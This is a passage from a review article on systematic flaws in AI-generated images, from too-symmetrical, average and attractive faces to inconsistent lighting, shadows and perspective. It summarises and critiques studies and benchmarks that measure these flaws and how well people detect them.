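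Poor data may still make the errors more common in large generators. Both collections contained only about 5,000 pictures, and Aithal and colleagues found that more data reduced the number of impossible samples in their simplest experiment. A large generator has far more hands to learn from, but also far more poses, objects and backgrounds. To measure the effect of hidden fingers, researchers would have to train the same network twice on equal numbers of hands, once with all the fingers visible and once with some covered. To test the effect of captions, they would keep the pictures the same and add descriptions of the fingers.

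Tests of finished models give some support to the idea that anatomy matters too. GPT Image 1 and FLUX.1 drew animals only slightly better than people, although paws, unlike hands, don't hold cups or go in pockets. Fu and colleagues found more counting errors for hands than for mugs, apples and clocks, and the fewest for plain shapes. Errors rose with the complexity of the objects, but the three models also differed in their training and in the number of pictures, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase comes from the hand's joints and poses.

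## Faces that are too symmetrical and too average

The face in a generated portrait can look too perfect even when the earrings don't match. The eyes are level, the nose sits on the midline, and the proportions are close to average. A real person could look like this, so a single such face isn't strictly an artifact. The regularity becomes clear only when researchers compare many generated faces with many photographs.

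A symmetrical face matches its own mirror image, while an average face is close to the mean of a population. A man with a very long, perfectly straight nose may have a symmetrical face that is far from average. But an average face is usually symmetrical, because averaging many faces cancels out their deviations to the left and right.

A face can have a regular shape and mismatched details because researchers measure the two at different scales. To measure shape, software marks a set of landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, and records only their positions, so a face with one brown eye and one blue eye can get a perfect symmetry score. Mismatched earrings don't affect the score either if the software ignores ears, as the widely used program MediaPipe does.

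### Symmetry and averageness measured on landmarks

Boudníková and Kleisner (2024), in *AI-generated faces show lower morphological diversity than real faces do*, compared photographs of 197 Czech men with 200 generated faces of European men, half from StyleGAN2 and half from DALL·E 2. They describe both generators as GANs, but DALL·E 2 is a diffusion model. All the faces had neutral expressions. The researchers marked 72 landmarks on each one, mirrored the whole set of points, and swapped the left and right labels. A face's asymmetry is the distance between the original points and the mirrored ones:

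asymmetry = √( Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − mᵢ‖² )

Here pᵢ is the position of landmark i, and mᵢ is its position in the mirrored face. A perfectly symmetrical face scores 0. If one corner of the mouth is 0.01 units higher than the other and everything else matches, both corners are 0.01 away from their mirrored positions, and the score is about 0.014.

The generated faces scored 0.007 lower than the photographs on average. They also varied less in shape, with a variance of 0.00173 for StyleGAN2 and 0.00143 for DALL·E 2, compared with 0.00396 for the photographs. Pooling the two generated sets raised the variance to 0.00289, which suggests that each generator's faces cluster around a different average.

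Selection may explain part of the difference in variety. All the DALL·E 2 faces came from one prompt for an ID photo, and a panel removed those that looked too old, too young or too emotional. But the photographs were of Czech men, a fairly uniform group, and a broader European sample would probably have been more varied. Pose also affects the asymmetry scores, because a slightly turned head looks asymmetrical in a flat picture.

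In *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, Ivory and Nightingale (2026) measured averageness instead. They used 400 faces from StyleGAN2, 400 from Adobe's diffusion model Firefly, and 400 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), the collection of online portraits on which Nvidia trained StyleGAN2. They used MediaPipe to mark 478 landmarks on each face. They then divided the faces into eight groups by sex and race, averaged the photographs in each group into a prototype, and measured how far every face in the group was from it.

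The average distance was 0.053 for photographs, 0.046 for StyleGAN2 and 0.047 for Firefly. Both kinds of generated face were about half a standard deviation closer to the prototype. The method slightly understated the distance for photographs, because each prototype was the mean of the same 50 photographs it was compared with. Expression also affects the distance, since an open mouth moves many landmarks. A generator that draws the same mild smile every time would look more average on this measure, even if its faces had varied bone structures.

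There is little direct evidence that diffusion models make faces too symmetrical. The DALL·E 2 result covers 100 generated men, from a model released in 2022, and the Firefly result is about averageness.

### AI hyperrealism

Many people take faces with regular features for real ones. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 White adults in the United States a mix of White faces, some photographed and some generated by StyleGAN2 without obvious artifacts. The participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. The researchers call this AI hyperrealism.

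They found the same effect in data that Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published in 2022, where people judged 69.5% of generated White faces and 52.2% of real ones to be human. For faces of other races, the figures were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. About 69% of the people in StyleGAN2's training photographs are White, which may have made its White faces especially convincing.

Miller and colleagues then asked 610 other people to rate the same faces, each for one of 14 qualities. The raters didn't know that some of the faces were generated. They found the generated faces more symmetrical, average, familiar, well-proportioned and attractive than the photographed ones, and less memorable.

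The viewers in the first experiment used some of these differences correctly. With the other qualities held equal, they were more likely to call a face generated if it was symmetrical or attractive. But they treated good proportions, familiarity and low memorability as signs of a real person, and these mistakes outweighed the correct judgements. A classifier that used only the 14 ratings identified 188 of the 200 faces correctly, so the viewers had misread qualities that could distinguish most of the generated faces from the real ones.

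People's ratings of a face's symmetry can differ from its measured symmetry. Even lighting from the front can make a face look more symmetrical without changing the position of its landmarks, and generators tend to favour such lighting, as the next section explains. Raters may also see an attractive face as more symmetrical than it is. StyleGAN2 faces score well on both the ratings and Boudníková and Kleisner's landmark measurements, but the two could easily differ for another generator.

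### Super-recognizers

In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) tested 36 super-recognizers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, and a control group of 89 motivated people. According to the security company Bitdefender, the test used 200 pictures, half photographs and half StyleGAN2 faces. UNSW reports that the researchers had removed pictures with obvious flaws.

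The super-recognizers did 7% better than these controls and 15% better than a typical sample. People with average ability did only slightly better than chance. But some controls beat some super-recognizers.

Dunn and colleagues measured averageness with face recognition networks and found that generated faces lay closer than real faces to the centre of the space of numbers that these networks produce. Super-recognizers were more likely to call a face generated if it was near the centre, but controls were not. The controls' result agrees with Ivory and Nightingale, who found that averageness had no clear effect on whether viewers in general classified a face correctly.

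Coverage of the study often mentions symmetry too. In UNSW's announcement, Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, described the most advanced generated faces as "highly symmetrical." The study's evidence for this is perceived symmetry, which Ivory and Nightingale list among the cues that super-recognizers used, and it doesn't establish how symmetrical the faces actually were.

*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used faces from the newer StyleGAN3. Without training, super-recognizers spotted 41% of the generated faces, and two control groups spotted 30% and 31%. The researchers trained other participants for about five minutes on artifacts, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or badly drawn hair. The training helped super-recognizers and controls by similar amounts. If super-recognizers had already been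 relying on such artifacts, it should have helped them less, so they were probably using other cues.

### Training people to notice regularity

Researchers at the Australian National University (ANU) have taught people to judge the whole face instead of looking for artifacts. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) based the lessons on the hyperrealism results. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) lists the six qualities they taught: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness.

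Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* reports that accuracy almost doubled. ANU reports that the best participants reached nearly perfect accuracy, and that a team at the University of Victoria in Canada found a similar improvement with new participants.

A near doubling is less surprising if people start out mistaking the signs of a generated face for signs of a real one. In the hyperrealism experiment, viewers recognised only 34% of the generated faces. If they had reversed all their answers, they would have recognised 66%. The training may work largely by teaching people to suspect well-proportioned, forgettable faces. Dawel and colleagues tested the training only on StyleGAN faces, and ANU says they have yet to find out whether it works for other generators.

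In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) showed 54 people a series of faces and later asked which of two faces they had seen before. Participants were right 72.9% of the time when the face they had seen was generated and 66.6% when it was real, which seems to contradict generated faces' low memorability ratings.

But the advantage depended on the other face in the pair. Participants were right 65.5% of the time when both faces were generated and 74.8% when both were real, as one would expect if generated faces resemble each other. In mixed pairs, they chose the generated face about 61% of the time, although it was the right answer in only half of them. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from a tendency to pick generated faces, which may have felt more familiar.

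### Hyperrealism did not appear with Firefly

The results change when the generated faces come from a diffusion model. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 people 20 FFHQ photographs and 20 Firefly faces for 2.75 seconds each. Participants judged about 74% of the photographs to be real, but only 43% of the Firefly faces. They classified 65.5% of all faces correctly. A separate test with cloned voices also found no hyperrealism.

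Participants also rated the Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than the photographs (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale), whereas Ivory and Nightingale had measured facial landmarks and found Firefly faces closer to the average. Both sets of Firefly faces came from the same collection. The smaller set may not have been typical of the collection, and people may also notice things that landmarks leave out, such as skin texture. Of the eight qualities participants could report using, only smooth skin was linked to better accuracy, and those who reported using symmetry were no more or less accurate.

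Participants decided whether a face was real before rating how much it would stand out in a crowd, so their suspicions may have influenced the distinctiveness ratings. Miller and colleagues avoided this by not telling their raters about the generated faces.

The studies differ in more than the type of generator. The Firefly test included Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces, while hyperrealism had previously appeared only for White ones. The Firefly test is still good evidence that the StyleGAN2 result doesn't apply to all generators.

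### Beauty bias in 27 generators

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited far more models in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, published in October 2026, but they measured attractiveness instead of symmetry or averageness. They produced 51,300 faces with 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. No prompt mentioned beauty. Most named a group, a sex and an occupation, such as a Korean female lawyer, and asked for a face turned towards the camera.

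The researchers compared these faces with 89,435 photographs from six collections, using three networks that predict attractiveness. On average, the generated faces scored 1.23 standard deviations higher than the photographs on the first network, which was trained on ratings by people in China, and 0.94 higher on the second, which used a multi-ethnic set of faces. On the third, which was trained on labels for celebrity photographs, the difference was 0.43. On both of the first two networks, 24 of the 27 generators scored significantly above the photographs.

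Nearly four fifths of the comparison photographs came from FairFace, a collection balanced by race, sex and age. The generated faces might have scored higher just because they looked like studio portraits. But when the researchers compared them only with standardised portraits from the Chicago Face Database, the gaps on the first two measures grew to 1.98 and 1.08. Results on the third measure were less consistent, and the photographs did better in three of the six collections.

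The audit also included 14,917 photographs of professional fashion models. The models scored higher than the generated faces on average, but 23% of the generated faces scored above the median fashion model. Among faces generated from prompts for women, 37% did.

Because the networks agreed only moderately with people, the researchers also asked 550 US adults to rate 1,374 of the faces on a seven-point scale. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points. People and networks disagreed about the trend over time:

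| Generator | Gap according to the networks (standard deviations) | Gap according to people (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney 7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney 8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

People found faces from three recent generators, Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and Grok Image, more attractive than the photographs. The networks scored these faces the same as the photographs or lower, so their scores alone would suggest that the bias is disappearing. The networks were trained on real photographs and may not detect whatever people like about newer generated faces, although Alvero and colleagues didn't test this.

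Faces generated from prompts for White people had the highest average scores on these measures of attractiveness, and those from prompts for Nigerians had the lowest. The networks that scored the faces may be biased, but the gap between White and Black faces was larger in generated pictures than in photographs. On the first measure, it was 0.61 standard deviations in generated pictures and 0.23 in photographs.

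Generated faces also varied more in attractiveness than photographed ones, with 1.5 to 2.8 times the variance on the first two measures. Their shapes could still fall within a narrow range, because the audit pools 27 generators with different styles, and attractiveness also depends on skin, apparent age and make-up.

In a separate experiment, 570 people assessed the same real job applicants. Those who had seen generated faces chosen for their attractiveness recommended 72.5% of the applicants for interview, compared with 77.4% among those who had seen ordinary photographs.

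### Flattering training photographs

The simplest explanation for attractive faces is that generators learn from flattering pictures. People choose which photographs to put online, and professionals retouch portraits. Developers may then filter the collection with an aesthetic scorer, a model that predicts how much people will like a picture. Alvero and colleagues cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues, which found that these scorers rate pictures of some demographic groups as higher quality than others. Even a generator that imitated such a collection perfectly would draw people more attractive than the general population.

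Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits this explanation. Its developers finished its training on pictures selected by an aesthetic scorer, and its faces scored 1.57 standard deviations above photographs on the audit's first measure. However, the audit didn't include a version trained without the filter, so it can't show how much of the gap the filter caused.

Flattering photographs can't fully explain the regularity of StyleGAN2's faces. Miller and colleagues took their real faces from FFHQ, StyleGAN2's training collection, as did Ivory and Nightingale, and the generated faces were still more average. In the audit, StyleGAN2 faces also scored about 0.4 standard deviations above FFHQ for attractiveness on the first two measures. Researchers may have caused some of the extra averageness if they removed unusual faces along with those that had artifacts. The rest must come from the generator or the way people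 use it.

A generator has to learn both the patterns that faces share and how much faces differ. If it matched its training set, it would draw unusual faces as often as they occur there. Scientific American repeats a common account that generators produce a typical face because they learn the shared patterns, but this doesn't explain what makes unusual faces rarer in the output than in the training set.

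### Truncation in StyleGAN

In StyleGAN, one such cause is a deliberate setting. The generator first turns its random numbers into another list of numbers, w, which controls the face. Unusual values of w often give poor pictures, because the training photographs contain few similar faces. Users can avoid these by moving w towards its average, w̄, before the network draws anything:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

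This is called truncation, and ψ is usually between 0 and 1. Suppose one number in the list averages 0.2 and comes out as 1.4 for a particular face. With ψ = 0.7, the generator uses 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 1.04 instead, and with ψ = 0.5 it uses 0.8. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every portrait shows practically the same person.

Truncation multiplies every deviation from the average by ψ, so it multiplies the variance by ψ². At ψ = 0.7, 49% of the variance in w remains. Boudníková and Kleisner found that their StyleGAN2 faces had 44% as much variance in shape as their photographs. The similarity is only suggestive, because they don't report ψ, they selected the faces, and face shape doesn't change in exact proportion to w.

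The setting also helps explain how a regular face can have mismatched details. Nvidia designed StyleGAN so that users could truncate only the numbers that control coarse features, such as pose and face shape, and leave the fine details unchanged. This would make an unusual jaw more ordinary without fixing a badly drawn earring.

Ivory and Nightingale found that faces from Firefly, a diffusion model, were almost exactly as average as those from StyleGAN2, a GAN. They suggest that truncation forces GAN faces to be average, and that diffusion models, which don't use it, draw on the full range of human variation. Their measurements make the second claim hard to accept, and diffusion models must lose unusual faces in some other way.

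### Mirrored training pictures

Developers often double a training set by adding a mirrored copy of every picture, as Nvidia did for StyleGAN2. This doesn't directly teach the generator to draw symmetrical faces.

Suppose a man's nose bends 3 millimetres to the left in a photo, and so 3 millimetres to the right in the mirrored copy. The average of the two pictures has a straight nose. Across the whole training set, mirroring makes the average face exactly symmetrical but leaves each face as asymmetrical as it was. A generator that imitated the set perfectly would draw crooked noses as often as they appear in the original photos, with half bending each way.

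Mirroring could matter when combined with truncation, because mirroring makes the average face symmetrical and truncation moves each face towards that average. At ψ = 0.7, the 3-millimetre bend would shrink to about 2.1 millimetres if the shape changed in proportion to w. Even then, mirroring probably adds little, because the average of thousands of ordinary photographs is already nearly symmetrical.

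A network might also blend a face with its mirror image into a symmetrical face, much as the small models trained by Aithal and colleagues produced numbers between two clusters. The researchers didn't test mirrored faces, so this is only a possibility.

### Guidance narrows some traits and leaves others alone

Guidance also reduces variety in diffusion models. A simple example of how it could affect faces treats guidance as an exponent on how well a picture fits the prompt.

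Suppose some facial trait has an average of 0 and a variance of 4 across all training portraits, and an average of 1 and a variance of 1 across portraits that match the prompt. If both follow bell curves, guidance at strength 3 gives

variance = 1 / (3/1 − 2/4) = 0.4

average = 0.4 × (3 × 1 − 2 × 0/4) = 1.2

Guidance makes the faces less varied, as truncation does, but it also moves their average past the average face for the prompt. A guided portrait of a woman may therefore look more conventionally feminine than the average woman in the training pictures.

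By the same calculation, guidance changes neither the average nor the variance of a trait that is unrelated to the prompt. If a nose is equally likely to be crooked with or without the word "woman", for example, the two curves are identical. Guidance should therefore increase symmetry only when the prompt makes symmetrical pictures more likely. "ID photo" may do so, because it implies a frontal pose and a neutral expression.

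DALL·E 2's narrow range of face shapes fits this explanation, but the prompt alone could have produced it. Generating portraits from the same prompt at several guidance strengths and measuring their facial landmarks would distinguish the two explanations.

### Preference tuning

Preference tuning could be a more direct cause of attractive faces. If people prefer pictures of good-looking subjects, a model that learns from their choices will produce more such pictures, even if the raters only meant to reward sharp focus or good composition. Alvero and colleagues consider preference tuning a likely cause, but their audit can't isolate its effect because new releases usually change the training data, filtering and architecture at the same time.

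The same problem affects a comparison of two Stable Diffusion models in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* by Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026). They asked each model for attractive faces, unattractive faces, and faces with neither description, and used an image-analysis network to measure which of the first two groups the third resembled more. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the third group tended to be closer to the unattractive faces. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the women's faces in that group had moved closer to the attractive faces, but the men's had not. These distances depend on what each model draws for "attractive", and don't show how people would rate the faces.

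Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a large beauty bias without preference tuning, so tuning isn't necessary to produce one. Newer releases aren't consistently more or less biased. In the human ratings, the gap grew by 0.65 points between Midjourney 6 and 8 but shrank by 0.25 points between GPT Image 1.5 and 2.

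## Lighting, shadows and perspective: what measurements show

Lighting errors can be found within a single image, whereas whether a generated face is too attractive depends on which real faces researchers compare it with. Every shadow and shaded surface in a photograph depends on where the light was, so they should all be consistent with the same lighting. Sometimes a ruler is enough to show that they aren't.

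### Rules that every photograph obeys

On a sunny street, the top of a lamp post, the tip of its shadow and the sun lie on one straight line. A camera keeps straight lines straight, apart from slight lens distortion, so a line drawn on the photograph from the tip of the shadow through the top of the post points at the sun. The same is true of every postbox and pedestrian, so all these lines must meet at one point, which may lie far outside the frame. The rule also holds for light from a desk lamp and for shadows on a wall.

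If the sun is behind the photographer, the lines meet in the lower half of the picture plane instead, and if it is directly above the camera, they never meet. Almost any two lines cross, so a useful test needs at least three. The test also assumes one dominant light, because a second lamp would give every object a second shadow.

Perspective follows similar geometry. If a point is X to the side of the camera, Y above it and Z in front of it, a camera with focal length f records it at

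(fX/Z, fY/Z)

Dividing by Z makes distant things appear closer together. With f = 1, two rails, one metre to either side of the camera, each appear 0.5 from the centre of the image at a distance of two metres, 0.1 at ten metres and 0.01 at a hundred, converging on a vanishing point. Lines that are parallel in the scene share a vanishing point even when they lie on different surfaces. For example, the edge of a kitchen counter shares one with the rows of floor tiles that run parallel to it.

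Flat mirrors give a third test. A line from any point on an object to its reflection meets the mirror at a right angle, so all such lines are parallel in the scene and must converge in the picture. (The reflections in a person's two eyes, discussed earlier, are a curved version of this test.)

Shading also reveals the light. A matt surface is brightest where it faces the light, and its brightness is roughly

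brightness = A + L · cos θ

where A is the ambient light from all around, L is the strength of the main light, and θ is the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the light. With A = 20 and L = 100, a patch that faces the light has a brightness of 120, one turned 60° away has 70, and one turned 90° or more has only the ambient 20. A sphere has patches facing in every direction, so its shading shows where the light is. Two spheres in the same sunlight should give the same answer.

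### DALL·E 2 in 2022

Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, applied the line tests to OpenAI's DALL·E 2. In 25 generated kitchens, the floor tiles converged correctly to within a few pixels, but the counters, which ran parallel to the tiles, had a different vanishing point. He also generated 25 pictures of three cubes on a pavement on a sunny day. Most of the shadows looked plausible, but the lines did not meet at one light source in any of the pictures. DALL·E 2 had learned the general appearance of weather, since it drew crisp shadows for a sunny day and none for a cloudy one.

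Mirror reflections were much worse. Farid asked for a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a vanity mirror, and in 22 of 25 pictures the reflection obviously didn't belong to the scene. Two pictures with more convincing reflections still failed the geometric test. He suggested that DALL·E 2's training images contained fewer mirrors than shadows.

A month later, *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) compared the shading in 50 generated pictures of a concrete sphere in a garden with that in 50 photographs, mostly from garden-supply shops. Farid described the light on each sphere with nine numbers: one for ambient light, three for its direction (up or down, left or right, front or back), and five for finer patterns, such as light from two opposite sides. The typical values for the generated and photographed spheres agreed fairly well, with an R² of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect.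 The lighting varied more across the generated spheres, and it more often came from both in front of the camera and behind it.

Farid then generated ten pictures with several grey spheres scattered on the ground and compared five spheres in each. Agreement between spheres in the same picture was weaker, with an R² of 0.54 for ambient light, 0.69 for direction and 0.65 for the finer patterns.

The 0.80 compares medians over 50 pictures, in which individual errors tend to cancel out, while the lower figures compare single spheres. The difference therefore doesn't show that DALL·E 2 matched real photographs better than it matched itself. Farid also had no photographs of scattered spheres to show how closely real ones agree when measured this way. The shadow test is stronger evidence because all 25 pictures failed it.

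### Classifiers that never see the picture

Drawing lines by hand is practical for 25 pictures but not for thousands. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, trained three neural networks to separate photographs from generated pictures without giving them any pixels. One network received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, and another received only the straight line segments. The third received a perspective field, a map of how each part of the picture is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

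The researchers used captions of real rooms and streets as prompts for Kandinsky 3, an open diffusion model. Generated pictures might have other giveaways, such as odd textures, so the researchers first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels. They then tested their three networks on the pictures it could not reliably classify. On indoor pictures where the pixel classifier did about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.51, the line network scored 0.82. On similarly difficult outdoor pictures, the perspective network scored 0.84. Scores in the main tests ranged from 0.72 to 0.97.

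The networks were trained only on Kandinsky's pictures, but they also recognised those from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly, PixArt and SDXL. They failed on pictures from DeepFloyd, which needed a separate network. Among 19,588 difficult indoor pictures from SDXL, the line and perspective networks each flagged about 87% and the shadow network about 65%. All three missed only 2%. The line and perspective networks tended to flag the same pictures, while the shadow network often caught different ones, such as a room with good perspective in which two chairs cast shadows from different lights.

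These percentages are not error rates, because a classifier can use any difference between the two sets, including harmless ones. If Kandinsky's rooms are less cluttered than real ones, for instance, the line network could use that difference even if every line were correct. Simple statistics about the lines and shadows separated the sets better than chance, which suggests that composition accounts for some of the result. The trained networks did better than those statistics, though, and maps of the regions that most influenced them often highlighted misdirected shadows and distorted walls.

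Mai (2025), one of the same researchers, reaches the same conclusion about geometry in a master's thesis, *Analysis of errors in generative image and video models*. This isn't independent confirmation, because the people and methods overlap. Mai also considers how to judge whether generated videos of robots are physically plausible.

Farid disagreed with Sarkar's group about what would fix the errors. The images from Google's Parti had become much more realistic as the model grew from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and Farid thought that larger models might eventually learn perspective in full. Sarkar and colleagues argued that accurate shadows require close coordination between distant parts of the picture, and speculated that this would take a change in the generator's structure. Later measurements give some evidence about the effect of size, but evidence about the cause of the errors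 comes mostly from experiments with synthetic suns and shadows, which the next section covers.

### Grey spheres in real photographs

Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026), in *Shedding Light*, developed Farid's sphere test into a benchmark with known answers. They started from an existing collection of 23,023 photographs of 1,006 indoor scenes, each scene lit by a flash pointing in different directions. Every photograph contains two light probes, a grey sphere and a chrome one, used to measure the light in the scene. The researchers hid both spheres behind flat grey circles and asked each generator to draw two matt grey spheres in their place.

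Their software found the new sphere and compared it with a simulated one, adjusting the simulated material and light until the two matched. The error is the angle between the light direction this gives and the direction measured from the highlight on the real sphere. These are the published median errors for eight of the 16 models:

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
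| FLUX.1 Fill | November 2024 | 12 | 11.4° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 6 | 11.9° |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | 9 | 15.7° |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 32 | 15.8° |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | January 2026 | 4 | 16.7° |
| HiDream-E1.1 | July 2025 | 17 | 24.8° |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | September 2025 | 17 | 28.2° |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 8 | 34.8° |

Google's Nano Banana 1 and 2 came slightly behind the two leaders. No later model beat FLUX.1 Fill, although the newest one in the test came out fifteen months after it. Size didn't predict accuracy either. Within one family, going from 4 to 9 billion parameters reduced the error by only about one degree, and the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 dev did no better than the 9-billion version. This counts against Farid's hope that larger models would solve the problem, at least for shading.

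The paper describes the models as spanning four years, but the one it labels SD 1.0 and dates to December 2021 is a version of SDXL, which came out in 2023. The true span is a little over three years. The correction doesn't reveal any progress, because the reported improvement from SD 1.0 to Stable Diffusion 2 becomes a decline from Stable Diffusion 2 to SDXL.

Differences in training also weaken comparisons within a model family. FLUX.1 Fill was trained specifically to fill in missing parts of a picture, while its FLUX.2 successors are general models. The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 in the test was also a general text-to-image model. Specialist training can't be essential to ranking highly, though, because Z-Image Turbo, a text-to-image model with an add-on for editing, came second.

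Guidance strength also affected some models' errors. When Giroux and colleagues raised it from 1 to 7 for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, the model's median error rose from 15.5° to 35.7°. Z-Image Turbo's rose from 11.8° to 49.4°, and few of its spheres were usable. FLUX.1 Fill's error hardly changed. Stable Diffusion 3.5 wasn't included in this comparison. The researchers ran it at a guidance strength of 8, so its last place may partly reflect that setting.

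### Light from the front and light from behind

Accuracy depended heavily on where the real light came from. With the three worst models excluded, the typical error was 11.5° for light from the front and 11.9° for light from above. It was between 20° and 23° for light from either side, and 41.9° for light from above and behind the scene.

The errors lean towards frontal light. On average across the models, the real light was about 1.8 times as far to the side as the light on the generated sphere. If the light on a generated sphere came from 30° to one side, the real light typically came from about 54°. Frontal light is probably common in training pictures, because photographers usually keep the light behind them to avoid leaving the subject in deep shadow. If the bias also affects portraits, it would help explain why people rate generated faces as symmetrical.

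Generators could produce a reasonable sphere by copying the brightness and colour of its surroundings. The researchers tested this by using the second sphere in each picture, since a nearby light reaches two places from different directions. For 12 of the 16 models, the median difference in light direction between the two generated spheres was within 5° of the true difference. Stable Diffusion 2 varied the direction too little and Stable Diffusion 3.5 varied it too much, by about 13°. Giroux and colleagues conclude that most of the models do more than match local colours. This evidence is limited because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a median, and both spheres can be wrong by the same amount.

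They suggest that the two Stable Diffusion models fail in opposite ways because of their attention layers. Version 2 uses attention only on coarse versions of the picture, which may favour a single direction for the whole scene. Version 3.5 lets every patch draw on every other patch, including irrelevant ones. But FLUX.1 Fill ranked first with the same general kind of transformer as Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

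Colour was easier. All 16 models had a median colour error below the level at which two colours look clearly different, and the median errors for FLUX.1 Fill and HunyuanImage were below the level at which people start to notice a difference. HunyuanImage did well on colour despite doing poorly on light direction, as one would expect if a generator can take the colour of the light from nearby walls.

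The method has its own error. On computer-rendered spheres with a known light, the software had a median error of 2.6°, and on the real spheres it differed from the highlight measurement by 9.4°. The best models' errors of 11° to 12° are so close to that difference that the test could hardly detect further improvement in them, though it could still detect improvement in the models at 16° or more.

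The measurements exclude unusable spheres, which probably makes the weaker models look better than they are. FLUX.1 Fill produced 142,379 usable spheres from 152,100 pictures, while Hunyuan produced only 12,055 from 76,050. Models that produced fewer usable spheres also tended to have larger errors on the ones that remained.

Giroux and colleagues also repeated Farid's nine-number analysis. They warn that its front-to-back component is the least reliable, because a picture shows only the near half of a sphere. A slight gloss or uneven texture can also look like a change in the light. These problems weaken Farid's finding that DALL·E 2 favoured light from the front and back. Although he measured the photographs in the same way, the generated spheres may have had different surfaces.

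### How large an error people notice

An error of 12° is hard to see. On a sphere 100 pixels across, with the light 30° to one side, the error moves the brightest point by about eight pixels, and the shading around that point changes gradually.

Giroux and colleagues compare their results with two earlier perception experiments. In 2010, Lopez-Moreno and colleagues asked people to pick out the object lit from a different direction. People began to do better than chance when the lighting differed by about 30° for computer-rendered shapes, and by 30° to 40° for real objects in complex scenes. In 2015, Tan and colleagues suggested a limit of 40° for outdoor photographs. Fifteen of the 16 generators had median errors below 30°, and only Stable Diffusion 3.5 had a median error in the range where people begin to notice.

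However, half of each model's errors are larger than its median, and light from above and behind produced a typical error of 42°. The perception experiments also used different objects and only a few scenes. Their results make it plausible that most viewers would miss most of these errors, but they don't give an exact cutoff for generated pictures.

Errors in light direction may be easier to see in cast shadows than in shading. A one-metre post casts a one-metre shadow when the sun is 45° above the horizon, but a shadow of about one and a half metres when the sun is 12° lower. The sphere benchmark measures only shading, so a model could do well on it and still draw shadows of the wrong length. But viewers often overlook errors in shadows too. Most of Farid's cubes looked plausible, and few of the viewers' comments in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues mentioned physical errors.

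If people rarely notice these errors, they will rarely give images lower preference ratings because of them. Giroux and colleagues suggest that developers may be training models to make attractive pictures instead of physically accurate ones, which would explain the lack of progress. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

### A lamp switched on and off

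In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) placed a floor lamp with a round bulb in indoor scenes as a light probe. They photographed each scene twice from the same position, with the lamp on and off. Their 3D-anchored Light Probe benchmark contains 1,000 such pairs. A generator receives one photograph from a pair and must switch the lamp on or off. The whole lamp is visible, so the generator can work out where the light comes from. The researchers can compare every part of its picture with the other photograph.

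A direct comparison would be unfair, because the generator may choose a brighter bulb or change the exposure. The researchers therefore divide the "on" picture by the "off" picture, pixel by pixel, to get a ratio E that shows how much brighter the lamp makes each spot. They then standardise the ratios:

S(E) = (E − median of E) / MAD of E

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the values from their median. Changing the bulb's strength or the overall exposure only multiplies every ratio by one constant and adds another, and the formula removes both. The main error measure, the standardised intensity error (SIE), is the average difference between S for the real picture and S for the generated one.

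Suppose the lamp makes five patches of wall 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times as bright. The first patch is in shadow, so it doesn't change. The standardised values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If a generator draws a bulb twice as strong, the ratios become 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, but the standardised values stay the same and the error is 0. If it also lets light leak into the shadow, so that the first ratio is 3 instead of 1, the first standardised value becomes −1 and the error is 0.2.

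The other measure, the low-frequency error (LFE), compares how quickly the ratio changes from one pixel to the next. It leaves out the steepest changes, which mostly come from edges and textures, so it measures whether the light fades gradually in the right way. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Model | SIE, lamp on | LFE, lamp on | SIE, lamp off | LFE, lamp off | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
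| Nano Banana Pro | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.77 | 1.65 | 1.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.88 | 1.64 | 0.87 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.24 | 1.77 | 0.98 | 1.66 | 3.3 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 1.57 | 1.71 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 3.8 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 1.75 | 1.78 | 2.14 | 1.80 | 5.5 |
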